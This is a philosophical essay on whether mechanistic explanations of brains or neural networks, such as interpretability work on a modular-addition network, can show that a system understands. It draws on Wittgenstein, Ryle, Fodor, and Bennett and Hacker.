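# Can a mechanistic explanation settle whether a system understands?

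## What is being asked when someone asks whether a mechanism shows understanding?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether discovering how a brain or a machine works inside can show that it understands something. Neuroscientists look for signs of understanding in brain activity, and AI researchers look for them in the computations of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Some philosophers answer both groups with the conceptual-versus-causal objection that causal findings cannot establish what understanding is, because they presuppose an answer. Understanding here means the grasp of a word, a rule, a situation or a subject, and the dispute is about which facts make up that grasp.

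Even a small case can start the disagreement. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. They found that the network treats each number as a turn around a circle, combines the two turns, and gets the answer from the final position.

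Two people can agree about the circle and still disagree about whether the network understands addition, because they differ in what they are prepared to call understanding. One may say that it does, since it evidently computes its answers instead of looking them up in a list. The other can accept the whole description and reply that the network has never counted anything, cannot explain a sum, and could not work out a customer's change. If they also agree about everything the network does and fails to do, more detail about the circle is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

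### Conceptual and causal questions

A conceptual question is about what counts as a thing of some kind, while a causal question is about what brings something about or enables it. In football, the question of what makes a shot a goal is conceptual, and the rules settle it. According to The FA's *Determining the Outcome of a Match* (2026), the whole of the ball must pass over the line, between the posts and under the crossbar, and the scoring team must have committed no offence. The question of what made the ball go in is causal, and the answer may be a gust of wind or a deflection off a defender's knee. A physicist could learn a great deal about why balls go in by filming ten thousand shots, but she would still need the rule to tell which shots were goals.

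The two kinds of question can overlap, though. Because the rule mentions offences, how the ball crossed the line sometimes matters to whether it was a goal. If a goalkeeper throws the ball the length of the pitch into the other net, the referee awards a goal kick instead of a goal. So a concept can make causal history relevant to whether it applies. If the concept of understanding does this, then some facts about mechanisms bear on understanding because of what the word means, and much of the dispute is over whether it does.

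Football also has an authority that writes down its rules, but nobody has done this for the word "understand". Ludwig Wittgenstein said in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in Cambridge in the 1930s, that many ordinary words have no sharp definition to discover, and that this is not a defect. He also warned against investigating scientifically what a word really means, as though something other than its users had given it its meaning.

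The same notes define two terms that much of the later argument depends on. A criterion is evidence that bears on whether a word applies, and does so because of the word's meaning. If doctors define "angina" (here a disease of the throat) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then the bacillus in a patient's blood is the criterion of angina. A symptom is evidence that bears on whether a word applies only because experience has shown a correlation. An inflamed throat is a symptom of angina, since doctors had to learn from cases that the two tend to occur together.

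Another example from the *Blue Book* concerns a mental state, toothache. People learn the phrase "she has toothache" partly from seeing sufferers hold their cheeks. Suppose a red patch is then found to appear on the cheek in all these cases. The patch is a symptom, and anyone who relies on it can defend doing so by pointing to the cases in which the patch and the held cheek coincided. If a critic demands the same sort of defence for relying on the held cheek, they will soon have nothing to appeal to but convention. The held cheek still doesn't prove that someone has toothache, because people can fake it.

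The line between criterion and symptom is not fixed either. Wittgenstein observed that doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which phenomena are criteria and which are symptoms, and it can be practical to redefine a disease by what used to be a symptom of it. The obvious candidates for criteria of understanding are things people do, such as using a word properly, explaining it, and noticing when someone else gets it wrong. A pattern of activity in a brain or a network seems at first to be a symptom at most, and it counts as one only if someone has matched it against cases of understanding they recognised in some other way.

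### Define, verify, defeat

People who say that a mechanism "settles" whether a system understands may mean different things. They may mean that to understand is to have that mechanism, that finding the mechanism shows the system understands, or that finding it shows the system only appears to understand.

In football, a different thing does each of these jobs. The rule defines a goal. Goal-line technology verifies one, and Team Grassroots' *Laws of the Game* allows it for that purpose in support of the referee, but the signal isn't what makes it a goal. The equipment covers only the goal line, so it cannot rule out a foul. A replay that shows the scorer handling the ball defeats the claim to a goal, even if the ball clearly crossed the line.

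A person can accept one of these roles for mechanisms and reject another. Suppose a teacher discovers that a pupil with full marks in arithmetic had the answer sheet under his desk. She withdraws her judgement that he understands the work, and she can do this without a theory of what understanding is. But she does not conclude that every pupil without an answer sheet understands it. She thinks the source of the answers can defeat a claim to understanding, but does not define or verify understanding. A doctor might instead use a mechanism to verify understanding but not to define it. He might treat a brain scan as good evidence that a silent patient follows his words, but deny that following them consists in the pattern on the scan.

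Someone who starts from a definition has less freedom. If understanding addition means having a certain mechanism, then finding the mechanism would verify understanding and its absence would defeat the claim, at least in principle, though our instruments might not be good enough to find it. Arguing from a mechanism to understanding requires a bridge principle, a premise that a system with this kind of mechanism thereby understands, or probably does. Finding the circle in the adding network does not establish such a principle.

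### What a mechanistic explanation explains

A mechanistic explanation explains how a system does something by describing its parts, what they do, and how they are organised. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard definition, describing mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". One of its examples is a nerve cell signalling to another. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, and the voltage across that cell's membrane changes. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The mechanism also depends on organisation, since the cells must lie close together and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right rate.

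For Machamer and colleagues, explaining how the signal came about means setting all this out with no step missing. They say an experimenter can test such an explanation by altering one part while the mechanism is running and watching what changes at the end. How far down the explanation goes depends on the field. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and don't go down to quantum physics.

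Every mechanism is a mechanism of something, which philosophers call the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) says that the phenomenon fixes the mechanism's boundaries, since a component belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon. A nerve cell sends signals, but it also repairs its membrane and takes in sugar. Whether those other processes belong in the account depends on whether a biologist wants to explain the signal or the cell's survival. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the point to neural networks, where researchers typically begin the search for a mechanism by picking out and describing some behaviour. They infer that it is a mistake to set the study of behaviour against the study of mechanisms.

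For the adding network, the phenomenon is easy to state without the word "understands". Given two numbers below 113, the network produces the right answer, and Nanda and colleagues explain how it does so. This explains an understanding of addition only if producing the right answers in this way amounts to understanding, and somebody has to take a view on that first. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker rest much of their case on the point that such conceptual questions must be answered before an explanation can count as an explanation of understanding.

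The answer also depends on what the system is supposed to understand. People who understand a word can normally use it and explain it, while those who understand a rule can apply it to new cases and tell correct applications from mistaken ones. Understanding a subject such as arithmetic requires more. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding is a grasp of how the aspects of a thing or a subject are connected. They distinguish it from a mere store of facts because it lets a person cope with unfamiliar circumstances.

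In ordinary life, a person can have one of these achievements without another. A child may know what "plus" means but make mistakes whenever she has to carry a ten. Her brother may carry flawlessly with no idea why the method works. The adding network takes in two numbers and an equals sign, with no plus sign, so there is hardly a word for it to understand. Its training also didn't include any multiplication or anything to count. If it understands anything, the best candidate is the rule.

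### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a calculation done in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next. A typical unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. With weights w, constant b and input list x, the unit computes max(0, w·x + b). Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, and they differ from one input to the next. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

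A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that tracks some property of the input. The activations of a layer with 512 units define a point in a 512-dimensional space, and that point may lie further along a particular direction whenever the text mentions, say, a bridge. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for such a direction and for the property it tracks. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the direction) from its content (the bridge). The distinction matters here because locating a vehicle does not by itself show what fixes its content.

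Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but does not by itself show that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough apparatus, one might recover the word from the ripples, but this would give no reason to think that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it.

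To learn whether a network uses the information, researchers change its activations and see how its output changes. They may delete a feature, which they call ablation, or amplify it, which they call steering. These interventions can show that a feature affects what the network does, but they leave open whether that is enough for the feature to count as part of an understanding of anything.

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that receives the letters ABABA and predicts B. Some of its components search for an earlier A, and others attend to the letter that came after it. This is only part of the computation from input to output, since it leaves out how the model recognises that the letters form a repeating pattern.

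Saphra and Wiegreffe also distinguish four uses of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", some of which cover almost any research on the inside of a model, or even the whole field of AI interpretability. The conceptual-versus-causal objection concerns the narrow technical use, which refers to research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal causal structure. A probe alone does not provide such an explanation. Researchers often do this work because many different algorithms can produce the same answers, so a network's good performance does not show which algorithm it uses.

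### Where people stand

Millière and Buckner treat the philosophical debates about what language models can do as debates about causal mechanisms, and they want researchers to look beyond behaviour to find those mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz hold that such findings bear on whether a model understands, but only within a theory of understanding. Their opponents take the deflationary view that language models match statistical patterns in text and understand nothing, much like the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a vast table. One could also hold, as in the example of the teacher and her answer sheet, that a mechanism can defeat a claim to understanding but never establish one. Bennett and Hacker maintain that causal discoveries cannot answer the conceptual question. Wittgenstein and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already denied that understanding is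 an inner process.

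## Why did Wittgenstein and Ryle deny that understanding is an inner process?

In his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, Wittgenstein denied that understanding a sentence is something that goes on inside a person after she hears the words, even though it seems to be. He did not think that better details would save this picture. Some theorists have since given it a technical form. Hacker (2012), in *Two Conceptions of Language*, quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that understanding a sentence involves a process of derivation, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that the mind or brain does the computing almost instantly and without our noticing.

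### The pupil and the number series

His main example, which begins at §143 of the book, is a lesson in which a teacher wants a pupil to write out the natural numbers. The teacher guides the pupil's hand from 0 to 9, but whether the pupil comes to understand depends on how he continues alone. He may write the figures in random order. Or he may make a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and then we are tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one.

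Suppose the pupil catches on. There is no particular point in the series at which the teacher can first say that he has mastered the system. An imaginary objector concludes that continuing the series only applies the understanding, and that the understanding itself must be a state that produces the correct use. Wittgenstein suspects that the objector is thinking of something like an algebraic formula from which one derives the series. But people can apply a formula in more than one way. A pupil who has learned to add 2 might continue 1000, 1004, 1008 and insist that he is going on as before, a case on which the philosopher Saul Kripke later built a sceptical argument about rules. So a formula inside the pupil would not guarantee that he understands, and the teacher still has to look at what he does with it.

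Mental images have the same weakness. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to a man's mind when he hears the word "cube", and he then calls a triangular prism a cube. The image doesn't rule this out, because the drawing fits the prism under some methods of projection. He might also picture the method of projection, perhaps as two cubes joined by lines, but he could apply that picture in various ways too.

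Sudden understanding looks more like an inner event. In §151, A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" B may have been trying out formulas and found n² + n − 1, which gives 19 when n is 4 and correctly predicts 29. He may have noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next gap is 12 and the next number is 41. He may simply have recognised the series. Or he may have said nothing and continued the series, with at most a feeling of "that's easy".

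None of these is B's understanding of the series. The formula could occur to him without his understanding the series, for instance if he remembered it from a book but had never learned algebra. He could also continue the series correctly without thinking of the formula. Wittgenstein also imagines a case in which nothing occurs to B except the words "Now I know how to go on", and says that in certain circumstances we should still agree that he knew.

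Someone may suspect that a hidden process lies behind all these cases. In §153, Wittgenstein asks why something should count as the understanding even if it were found in every case, and how anyone could know what to look for if the process is hidden. The second question is not so hard to answer. Doctors could look for the cause of cholera before they knew what it was because they could already recognise the patients. But this answer strengthens the first question, since anyone who searches for understanding in this way must already have another means of telling who understands.

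In §154, Wittgenstein advises us to stop thinking of understanding as a mental process at all, and to ask in what circumstances we say that someone knows how to go on. His examples of mental processes are a pain growing and fading, and hearing a tune. In B's case, the relevant circumstances are that he has learned algebra and has used such formulas before. It also matters that people who think of the formula usually do continue the series, which Wittgenstein says in §179 we know from experience. But B is not reporting any of this when he speaks. Wittgenstein suggests that we might call B's words a signal, and that we judge whether he gave it correctly by what he does next. If B gets stuck, we may say, depending on the case, that he was wrong or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't.

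### Understanding as an ability

In §150 Wittgenstein says that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understands". He uses "grammar" to mean the ways we use a word. In brackets he adds "'Mastery' of a technique". This remark is the source of the view that to understand something is to be able to do certain things, which we can call the ability view.

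Some of Wittgenstein's evidence comes from how we talk about time. A person can have been in continuous pain since yesterday, and we can ask when it got less. She can also have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to say that she had understood it continuously, and odder to ask when her understanding lessened. Wittgenstein also asks whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move, and whether he knows the whole of chess during each move. Abilities do not raise these puzzles, since nobody thinks that a woman who can swim must have some inner process of swimming going on while she sits on a bus.

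In §149, Wittgenstein considers whether the ability might itself be a state of the brain, using the example of knowing the alphabet. He says that people who call this knowledge a state of the mind are thinking of the state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains what the person does. But then there should be two criteria for being in that state, one based on what the apparatus does and the other on how it is built. We can tell that a clock is wound, for example, by watching its hands or by opening the back and looking at the spring. But normally we can tell that a child knows the alphabet only by hearing her recite it. Saying that she recites it because she is in the alphabet-knowing state explains nothing if our only evidence for that state is that she recites it.

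Science could supply the missing second criterion. The researchers who studied the small adding network can describe how it rotates its inputs around a circle without mentioning whether its answers are right. If neuroscientists could describe a child's brain that well, they would have a criterion separate from the child's performance, but they would have to decide which criterion counted when the two disagreed. If a child recited the alphabet perfectly, forwards and backwards, and a scan did not show the expected state, most people would conclude that the neuroscientists had described the wrong state.

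### The human reading-machine

From §156 Wittgenstein examines reading, leaving aside whether the reader understands the text. Reading here includes saying aloud what is on the page, taking dictation and playing from a score. A practised reader can do it while thinking about something else. A beginner spells out the words, guesses some from the context and perhaps knows parts of the page by heart, and his teacher then says that he is not really reading. Yet when the two of them say a particular word, the same thing may be going through their minds. We are therefore inclined to say that the difference must lie in the unconscious mind or the brain, and that two different mechanisms must be at work there. Wittgenstein replies that these mechanisms are only hypotheses, which we construct to explain and sum up what we observe.

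He then imagines that we use human beings, or creatures of some other kind, as reading-machines, trained to respond to written words with the right sounds. An untrained pupil sees a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. An onlooker says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting further words right, until the teacher says "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher was wrong about the early word or the pupil only began to read later, and which word was the first that he read.

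Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil read first, unless someone lays down a definition. We might agree, for instance, that it is the first word of his first run of fifty correct ones. Without a definition there is nothing left to find out, because everyone knows what the pupil did. The change was in his behaviour, and it was gradual, much as a man goes bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald.

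The question of when reading began does have an answer if "reading" is understood in other ways. If it means having a certain experience while passing from marks to sounds, the pupil can say at which word he first had that experience. If the reader is an actual machine that turns marks into sounds, as a pianola turns a roll of punched paper into music, an engineer could say that it began to read only after he had wired certain parts together. But with the living reading-machines, "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, and Wittgenstein says that this concept was quite independent of any mechanism, mental or otherwise.

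A neural network acquires its skill through training, as the pupils do, but engineers can stop the training at any stage and look inside the network, as they can with a pianola. Wittgenstein's contrast between the two therefore doesn't settle whether it makes sense to ask which sum the adding network added first.

In §158 an objector says that the question about the pupil seems senseless only because we know too little about the brain. If we knew more, we could look into the pupil's brain, see which connections the training had set up, and tell at which word the "reading connexion" was finally in place. The objector feels that it must be like that. Wittgenstein asks whether this "must" is a claim about what is probable or an a priori claim, one we can know without investigating. If the connection is only probable, he asks how probable it is and what the objector really knows about these things.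 If the claim is a priori, that only means that we find this form of account very convincing.

The challenge about what anyone really knows is somewhat weaker now that neuroscientists have good evidence that learning to read changes the brain. But they would still have to identify which change was the reading connection by comparing pupils who could already read, by the teacher's standards, with pupils who could not. If the brain changed as gradually as the behaviour, the brain change would not identify a first word either. If the scans showed an abrupt change one afternoon, someone could propose counting the next word as the first one read. This would be a new definition, like the run of fifty, though it might be more useful.

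Wittgenstein also considers whether a conscious act is what makes something reading. A man who has learned a Russian sentence by heart, and recites it while looking at the Cyrillic letters, knows that he is only pretending to read. But Wittgenstein also imagines a fluent reader who is given a text he has never seen, along with a drug that makes him feel as if he were reciting from memory. Presumably we would still say that he was reading, since he gets through an unfamiliar page without a mistake.

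Another suggestion is that reading means deriving the sounds from the letters. The clearest case of deriving is a pupil who copies print into handwriting by looking up each letter in a table. If he always writes b for A and c for B, he still seems to be deriving, but using the table differently. Suppose he instead changes his method as he goes, writing n for the first A, o for the next and p for the one after. At some point this becomes indistinguishable from writing at random, and nobody can say where. Wittgenstein compares looking for the essence of deriving beneath all these cases to stripping the leaves off an artichoke to find the real artichoke. He concludes that we use "to read" for a family of cases, with different criteria in different circumstances.

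On this view, where the output comes from matters as well as the output itself. The beginner who knows the page by heart says the right words but isn't reading, because the words come from memory. His teacher can find this out without looking inside him, by turning to a page he has never seen.

### Does anything in the brain have to correspond to thinking?

Wittgenstein went further in remarks that, according to Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, he dictated to a typist in the late autumn of 1947. They also appear in *Zettel* (§§608–610), a collection of his notes published after his death. He says that no supposition seems more natural to him than that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could read thoughts off brain processes. He assumes that a system of impulses goes out from his brain when he talks or writes, but he asks why the system should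 continue further towards the centre, and why the order should not come, so to speak, out of chaos.

He compares this to a plant whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant, although nothing in the seed corresponds to that plant. The only way to predict what will grow is to find out where the seed came from. Similarly, he says, it may be impossible to study some psychological phenomena physiologically because nothing physiological corresponds to them. When someone recognises a man he met years ago and remembers his name, Wittgenstein asks why the earlier meeting must have left a trace in the nervous system. If this upsets our concept of causality, he says, it is high time someone upset it. According to *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973), these remarks come from a longer passage where Wittgenstein denies that thinking is any sort of process in the head,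 whether a physiological one or the working of "a nebulous mental entity".

These remarks are harder to defend than the ones about reading. Biologists have since found what in the seed corresponds to the plant, namely its DNA, without giving up causality. Doctors had known since the nineteenth century that injuries to particular parts of the brain tend to take away particular language abilities, which is hard to reconcile with chaos at the centre. But Wittgenstein may have meant only that the word "thinking" does not guarantee a matching process in the brain, in which case neuroscientists could still find one. If he meant that there is none, no scan could even be evidence of what a person is thinking. His arguments about the number series and the reading-machines don't commit anyone to that.

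### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked a similar picture with an argument closer to a proof. He called his target the intellectualist legend, the view that doing something intelligently always takes two steps, first considering a suitable rule or plan and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook from it.

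Suppose the legend is right that an action is intelligent only if an inner act of considering some rule comes before it and guides it. People can consider rules well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might think of a recipe, which would be a silly thing to consider. So the considering must itself be intelligent if it is to make the rescue intelligent. By the legend's own standard, another inner act must then come before it, in which he considers how best to decide what to consider. That act must also be intelligent, so it needs one before it, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently, but people do, so the legend is false.

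Ryle finds the same problem in applying a rule once someone has thought of it, because a general rule has to be applied to particular situations. A soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy. He must also be able to apply them, and a further principle about how to do so would not help. Wittgenstein's man with the cube is in a similar position when he adds a picture of the method of projection.

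Ryle concludes that what makes operations sensible or silly is "not their parentage but their procedure". He gives the example of a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. A clumsy man might fall in the same way, but the clown does it after much rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him and so as not to hurt himself. The spectators admire this visible performance, not a second one in his head.

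The regress arises only if the inner acts have to be intelligent themselves, and in most mechanisms that scientists propose, they don't. A nerve cell doesn't choose wisely or foolishly between maxims when it fires, and a unit in a neural network doesn't consider whether to multiply. If a long chain of such steps leads to the rescue, no cleverer step is needed before each one. Chomsky's unconscious computations also avoid the regress, provided that they just happen in the brain and nothing there has to understand the rules of grammar to follow them.

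### Skills as dispositions

Ryle replaces the hidden act with a disposition. Calling sugar soluble means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, so it is soluble even in the packet, where nothing is happening to it. Unlike solubility, a skill shows itself in indefinitely many ways. Pride does too, so Jane Austen could not present the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* by naming one thing she tended to do, and had to show her acting, speaking and thinking in a thousand situations.

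Ryle applies this to a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To find out whether it was luck or skill, we watch whether he can do it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and we consider his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour. No single sign proves that he can shoot, but a modest collection usually leaves no reasonable doubt. Ryle says these questions are about capacities and habits, not causes. His explanations of what people do are more like "the glass broke when the stone hit it, because it was brittle" than like "the glass broke because a stone hit it".

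Ryle held that understanding is part of knowing how. A spectator who can't play chess sees the same moves as one who can, but he has no idea whether they are clever or stupid. He needs some competence at chess to tell, and a theory of what goes on in the players' minds would not help him. The competence need not be great, since a good drama critic may be a poor actor.

Ryle also argues that our criteria for intelligent behaviour can't have come from a theory of its causes. Descartes accepted that mechanical causes explain how bodies move, and he and his successors supposed that intelligent behaviour must have another kind of cause, in an immaterial mind. But people could already tell sense from nonsense and good arithmetic from bad. Otherwise there would have been no difference for the new causes to explain. The argument applies equally if the proposed causes are brain circuits, though it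 doesn't show that the criteria could never change.

### What if understanding has causes?

The obvious reply to Ryle is that a disposition normally has a causal basis. Sugar dissolves because water molecules attract the molecules at the surface of the crystal strongly enough to pull them into the liquid. This explains why sugar is soluble, and a neuroscientist might one day explain in the same way why the soldier can shoot. Ryle gives no good reason to rule this out. When he says that the glass broke because it was brittle, one can still ask why it was brittle.

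Salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but salt separates into charged particles while sugar molecules stay whole. This counts against a bolder critic who says that solubility simply is the molecular structure behind it, since the two substances share the behavior but not the structure. If understanding is like solubility, two people could both understand a word although rather different things went on in their brains.

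The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied more generally in *The Language of Thought* (1975), which defends the idea that thinking is computation with symbols in the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he admitted that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to conceptual questions.

Fodor responds to this problem by distinguishing conceptual from causal explanations. His example is Wheaties, an American cereal advertised as "the breakfast of champions". A conceptual explanation of what makes it the breakfast of champions is that a fair number of champions eat it for breakfast, since that is what being the breakfast of champions means. A causal explanation is that it contains vitamins that help to make people champions. Both could be true. Similarly, the clown's tumbling may be clever because of how, when and where he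 does it, as Ryle says, and a psychologist may still look for the mental processes that enable him to do it.

The philosopher Julia Tanney thinks Fodor's replies fail. In her commentary in the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, she asks whether mental processes that resemble the workings of a computer are a modern version of Descartes' special causes. They may be, but that would only be an objection to the particular processes Fodor believed in. The clown's skill would still have some cause. I think Fodor is right that the two kinds of answer can both be true.

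His example doesn't help anyone who wants to explain what understanding is by describing a mechanism, though. A nutritionist could know everything about the vitamins in Wheaties without knowing whether any champion ate the cereal.

Fodor also charged that "confusing mentalism with dualism is the original sin of the Wittgensteinian tradition" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*). Mentalism here is the view that inner mental states explain what people do, and a mentalist can believe that those states are brain states. The charge has some force against Ryle, who spends much of his book on the immaterial ghost, but less against Wittgenstein, whose objector in §158 is talking about the brain.

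Fodor also denied that we need a logical connection between mental words and behaviour to know about other people's minds. Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, defends such a connection, although he rejects behaviourism, the theory that talk about minds reduces to talk about bodily behaviour. He holds that behaviour is only evidence of mental life, but that it is evidence because of what mental words mean. If Fodor is right, using a word properly is just a symptom of understanding it, and a pattern in the brain might turn out to be a better symptom. If Kenny is right, proper use is evidence of understanding because of what "understanding" means, and a pattern in the brain could not become that kind of evidence just by correlating with proper use.

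The argument against identifying understanding with an inner process survives these replies. It rules out images, formulas and feelings, because a person can have any of them without understanding, and can understand without them. It is less decisive against a brain process that nobody has yet described. If someone found one that occurs whenever people understand, she would still have to explain why it is the understanding and not something that makes understanding possible. Neither Wittgenstein's examples nor Ryle's regress shows that understanding has no causes, or that its causes can't be evidence for it. B's formula was good evidence that he could continue the series because people had learned from experience that the two go together, and a pattern of brain activity could become good evidence in the same way.

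## Why do Bennett and Hacker hold that conceptual questions come before causal ones?

Anyone who looks in the brain for the process of understanding needs some other way to tell who understands. Bennett and Hacker base their critique of neuroscience in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003; second edition 2022) on points of this kind. They leave questions about the nervous system to experiment, but they deny that experiments can answer questions about concepts such as memory, thought and perception. They write that "conceptual questions antecede matters of truth and falsehood", because a statement has to make sense before it can be true or false. Neuroscientists can find out whether damage to some region of the brain impairs memory, but they can't find out in the same way what counts as remembering, since they relied on some view of that when they decided whose memory was impaired.

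### The argument in steps

Bennett and Hacker discuss many psychological concepts, and they don't set out their argument as a list. Applied to understanding, it comes to roughly this:

1. To discover what causes or enables understanding, researchers must first identify cases of it.
2. They cannot identify every case by correlation, so they must identify some by criteria.
3. The criteria of understanding lie in what a creature says and does in its circumstances.
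4. A causal finding about understanding therefore presupposes those criteria.
5. So it cannot replace them.

The first step in their argument is hard to dispute. Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know what happens in people's brains when they understand spoken English. She plays English sentences to English speakers and to people who speak only Finnish, and compares their brain scans. Before she can learn anything from the scans, she has to sort her volunteers into the two groups, which she does by talking to them.

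Bennett and Hacker (2006) argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* that, because a correlation links two things, nobody can observe that a pattern on a scan goes with understanding unless they can recognise understanding without the pattern. If they recognise it by something else that correlates with it, such as a questionnaire score, someone must have checked that correlation too, and the checking has to end with a criterion for understanding.

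In a foreword to the second edition of Bennett and Hacker's book, the physiologist Denis Noble imagines watching his own brain in perfect detail while he thinks about the square root of minus 1. He says he would have no idea how to interpret what he saw, and that the neuroscientists beside him wouldn't either until he told them what he was thinking, which he could have done without the equipment.

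Critics have most reason to question the third step. Hacker (2015), in *Some Remarks on Philosophy and on Wittgenstein's Conception of Philosophy*, gives the example of someone who hears "Pass the butter, please". She can show that she has understood by passing the butter, by reporting correctly what the speaker asked for, or by explaining what the words mean. Hacker calls these performances criteria of understanding, so on his view nobody had to discover that they are connected with it. Children learn a word like "understand" partly by learning what sort of behaviour, in what circumstances, entitles them to apply it to other people. A person can also understand without showing it, for example if she dislikes the speaker and chooses not to pass the butter.

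If the first three steps are right, so is the fourth. The neuroscientist's finding about English depends on sorting the volunteers correctly, and mistaking a silent English speaker for a Finn would make her results worse. The fifth step is less clear. "Cannot replace" might mean that she could not have started with the scans, or that she can never come to rely on them instead, and the argument so far supports only the first reading.

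### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that conceptual work comes first in the order of inquiry. Even this needs a premise that is not on the list, namely that researchers who rely on their everyday competence with a concept are liable to go wrong when they frame their hypotheses or interpret their results. The premise is needed because the neuroscientist has to recognise people who understand English, and she can do that as well as anyone without a philosophical account of understanding. Hacker himself says that a person may use "almost" and "nearly" perfectly well and be unable to say how they differ.

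Bennett and Hacker support that premise with examples. They say Newton's experiments on light made a lasting contribution to science, although he drew the confused conclusion that colours are sensations. In a worse kind of case, scientists study hunger and thirst in the belief that they are studying the emotions. Their experiments may be good, but they are not about the emotions. Bennett and Hacker compare such confusions to hidden reefs, which make a sea dangerous but still navigable. This is a good reason to clarify a concept when it is causing trouble, but not much of a reason to postpone every experiment until the conceptual work is finished.

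A stronger conclusion, that causal findings can only be symptoms of understanding rather than criteria for it, requires two assumptions. The first is that the criteria include nothing about how behaviour comes about. That is doubtful, since a goal doesn't count if the scorer handled the ball, and a child who recites a page from memory isn't reading it. Bennett and Hacker speak of behaviour in its circumstances, and those circumstances might well include its source. The second assumption is that the criteria will stay as they are, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam denied.

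Hacker has a shorter argument against identifying belief with anything in the brain. A mental state, such as anxiety or intense concentration, ends when a person falls asleep, and someone can interrupt it. Beliefs do not lapse during sleep, and nobody is interrupted in the middle of believing that the First World War ended in 1918. He infers that belief isn't a state at all, so it can't be a state of the brain. But the word "state" has wider uses. A door can be in a locked state all night, and the connections between a woman's nerve cells can stay much the same while she sleeps. Hacker may be right that her belief is not one of those connections, but the way we talk about mental states like anxiety doesn't show that he is.

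Causal findings can be useful evidence even if they are only symptoms. Suppose doctors have examined ten thousand people with toothache and found Wittgenstein's red patch on the cheek of every one. If a man with an exam that morning holds his cheek but has no patch, they may reasonably suspect that he is faking. So a symptom can defeat a claim that rests on a criterion, and in another patient it can help to verify one, but it can't define toothache.

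Bennett and Hacker's argument allows that causal findings can bear on whether a human being understands, and they don't claim otherwise. They accept that neuroscientists can discover which neural states go with being conscious, and a reliable correlation is evidence. To conclude that causal findings never bear on whether something understands, one would have to add either that correlations are never evidence, which is false, or that it makes no sense to say that the thing understands. Bennett and Hacker hold the second view about some things. They say it makes no sense to ascribe thought to an oyster, because there is no such thing as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. If they are right, we don't need to dissect an oyster to settle whether it thinks.

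What understanding is and whether a particular person understood something are different questions, and confusing them easily leads to the strongest conclusion. Hacker says that no empirical discovery can solve a philosophical problem, any more than a discovery in physics can solve a problem in mathematics. This may be true of the first question. But whether Mrs Jones understood the consent form she signed on Tuesday is a question of fact. A scan showing that she had a severe stroke on Monday night, in a part of the brain that people need for language, would be a causal finding that bears on it.

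### The mereological fallacy

Bennett and Hacker's second argument concerns what sort of thing can understand. They say that neuroscientists commit a mereological fallacy, a mistake about parts and wholes, when they ascribe to the brain or part of it psychological attributes that only the whole animal can have. On their view, a brain cannot be angry, just as it cannot weave or build. They trace the point to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man pities or learns with his soul than that his soul does so. Anthony Kenny criticized a similar mistake in 1971, which he called the homunculus fallacy, after the homunculus, or little man in the head.

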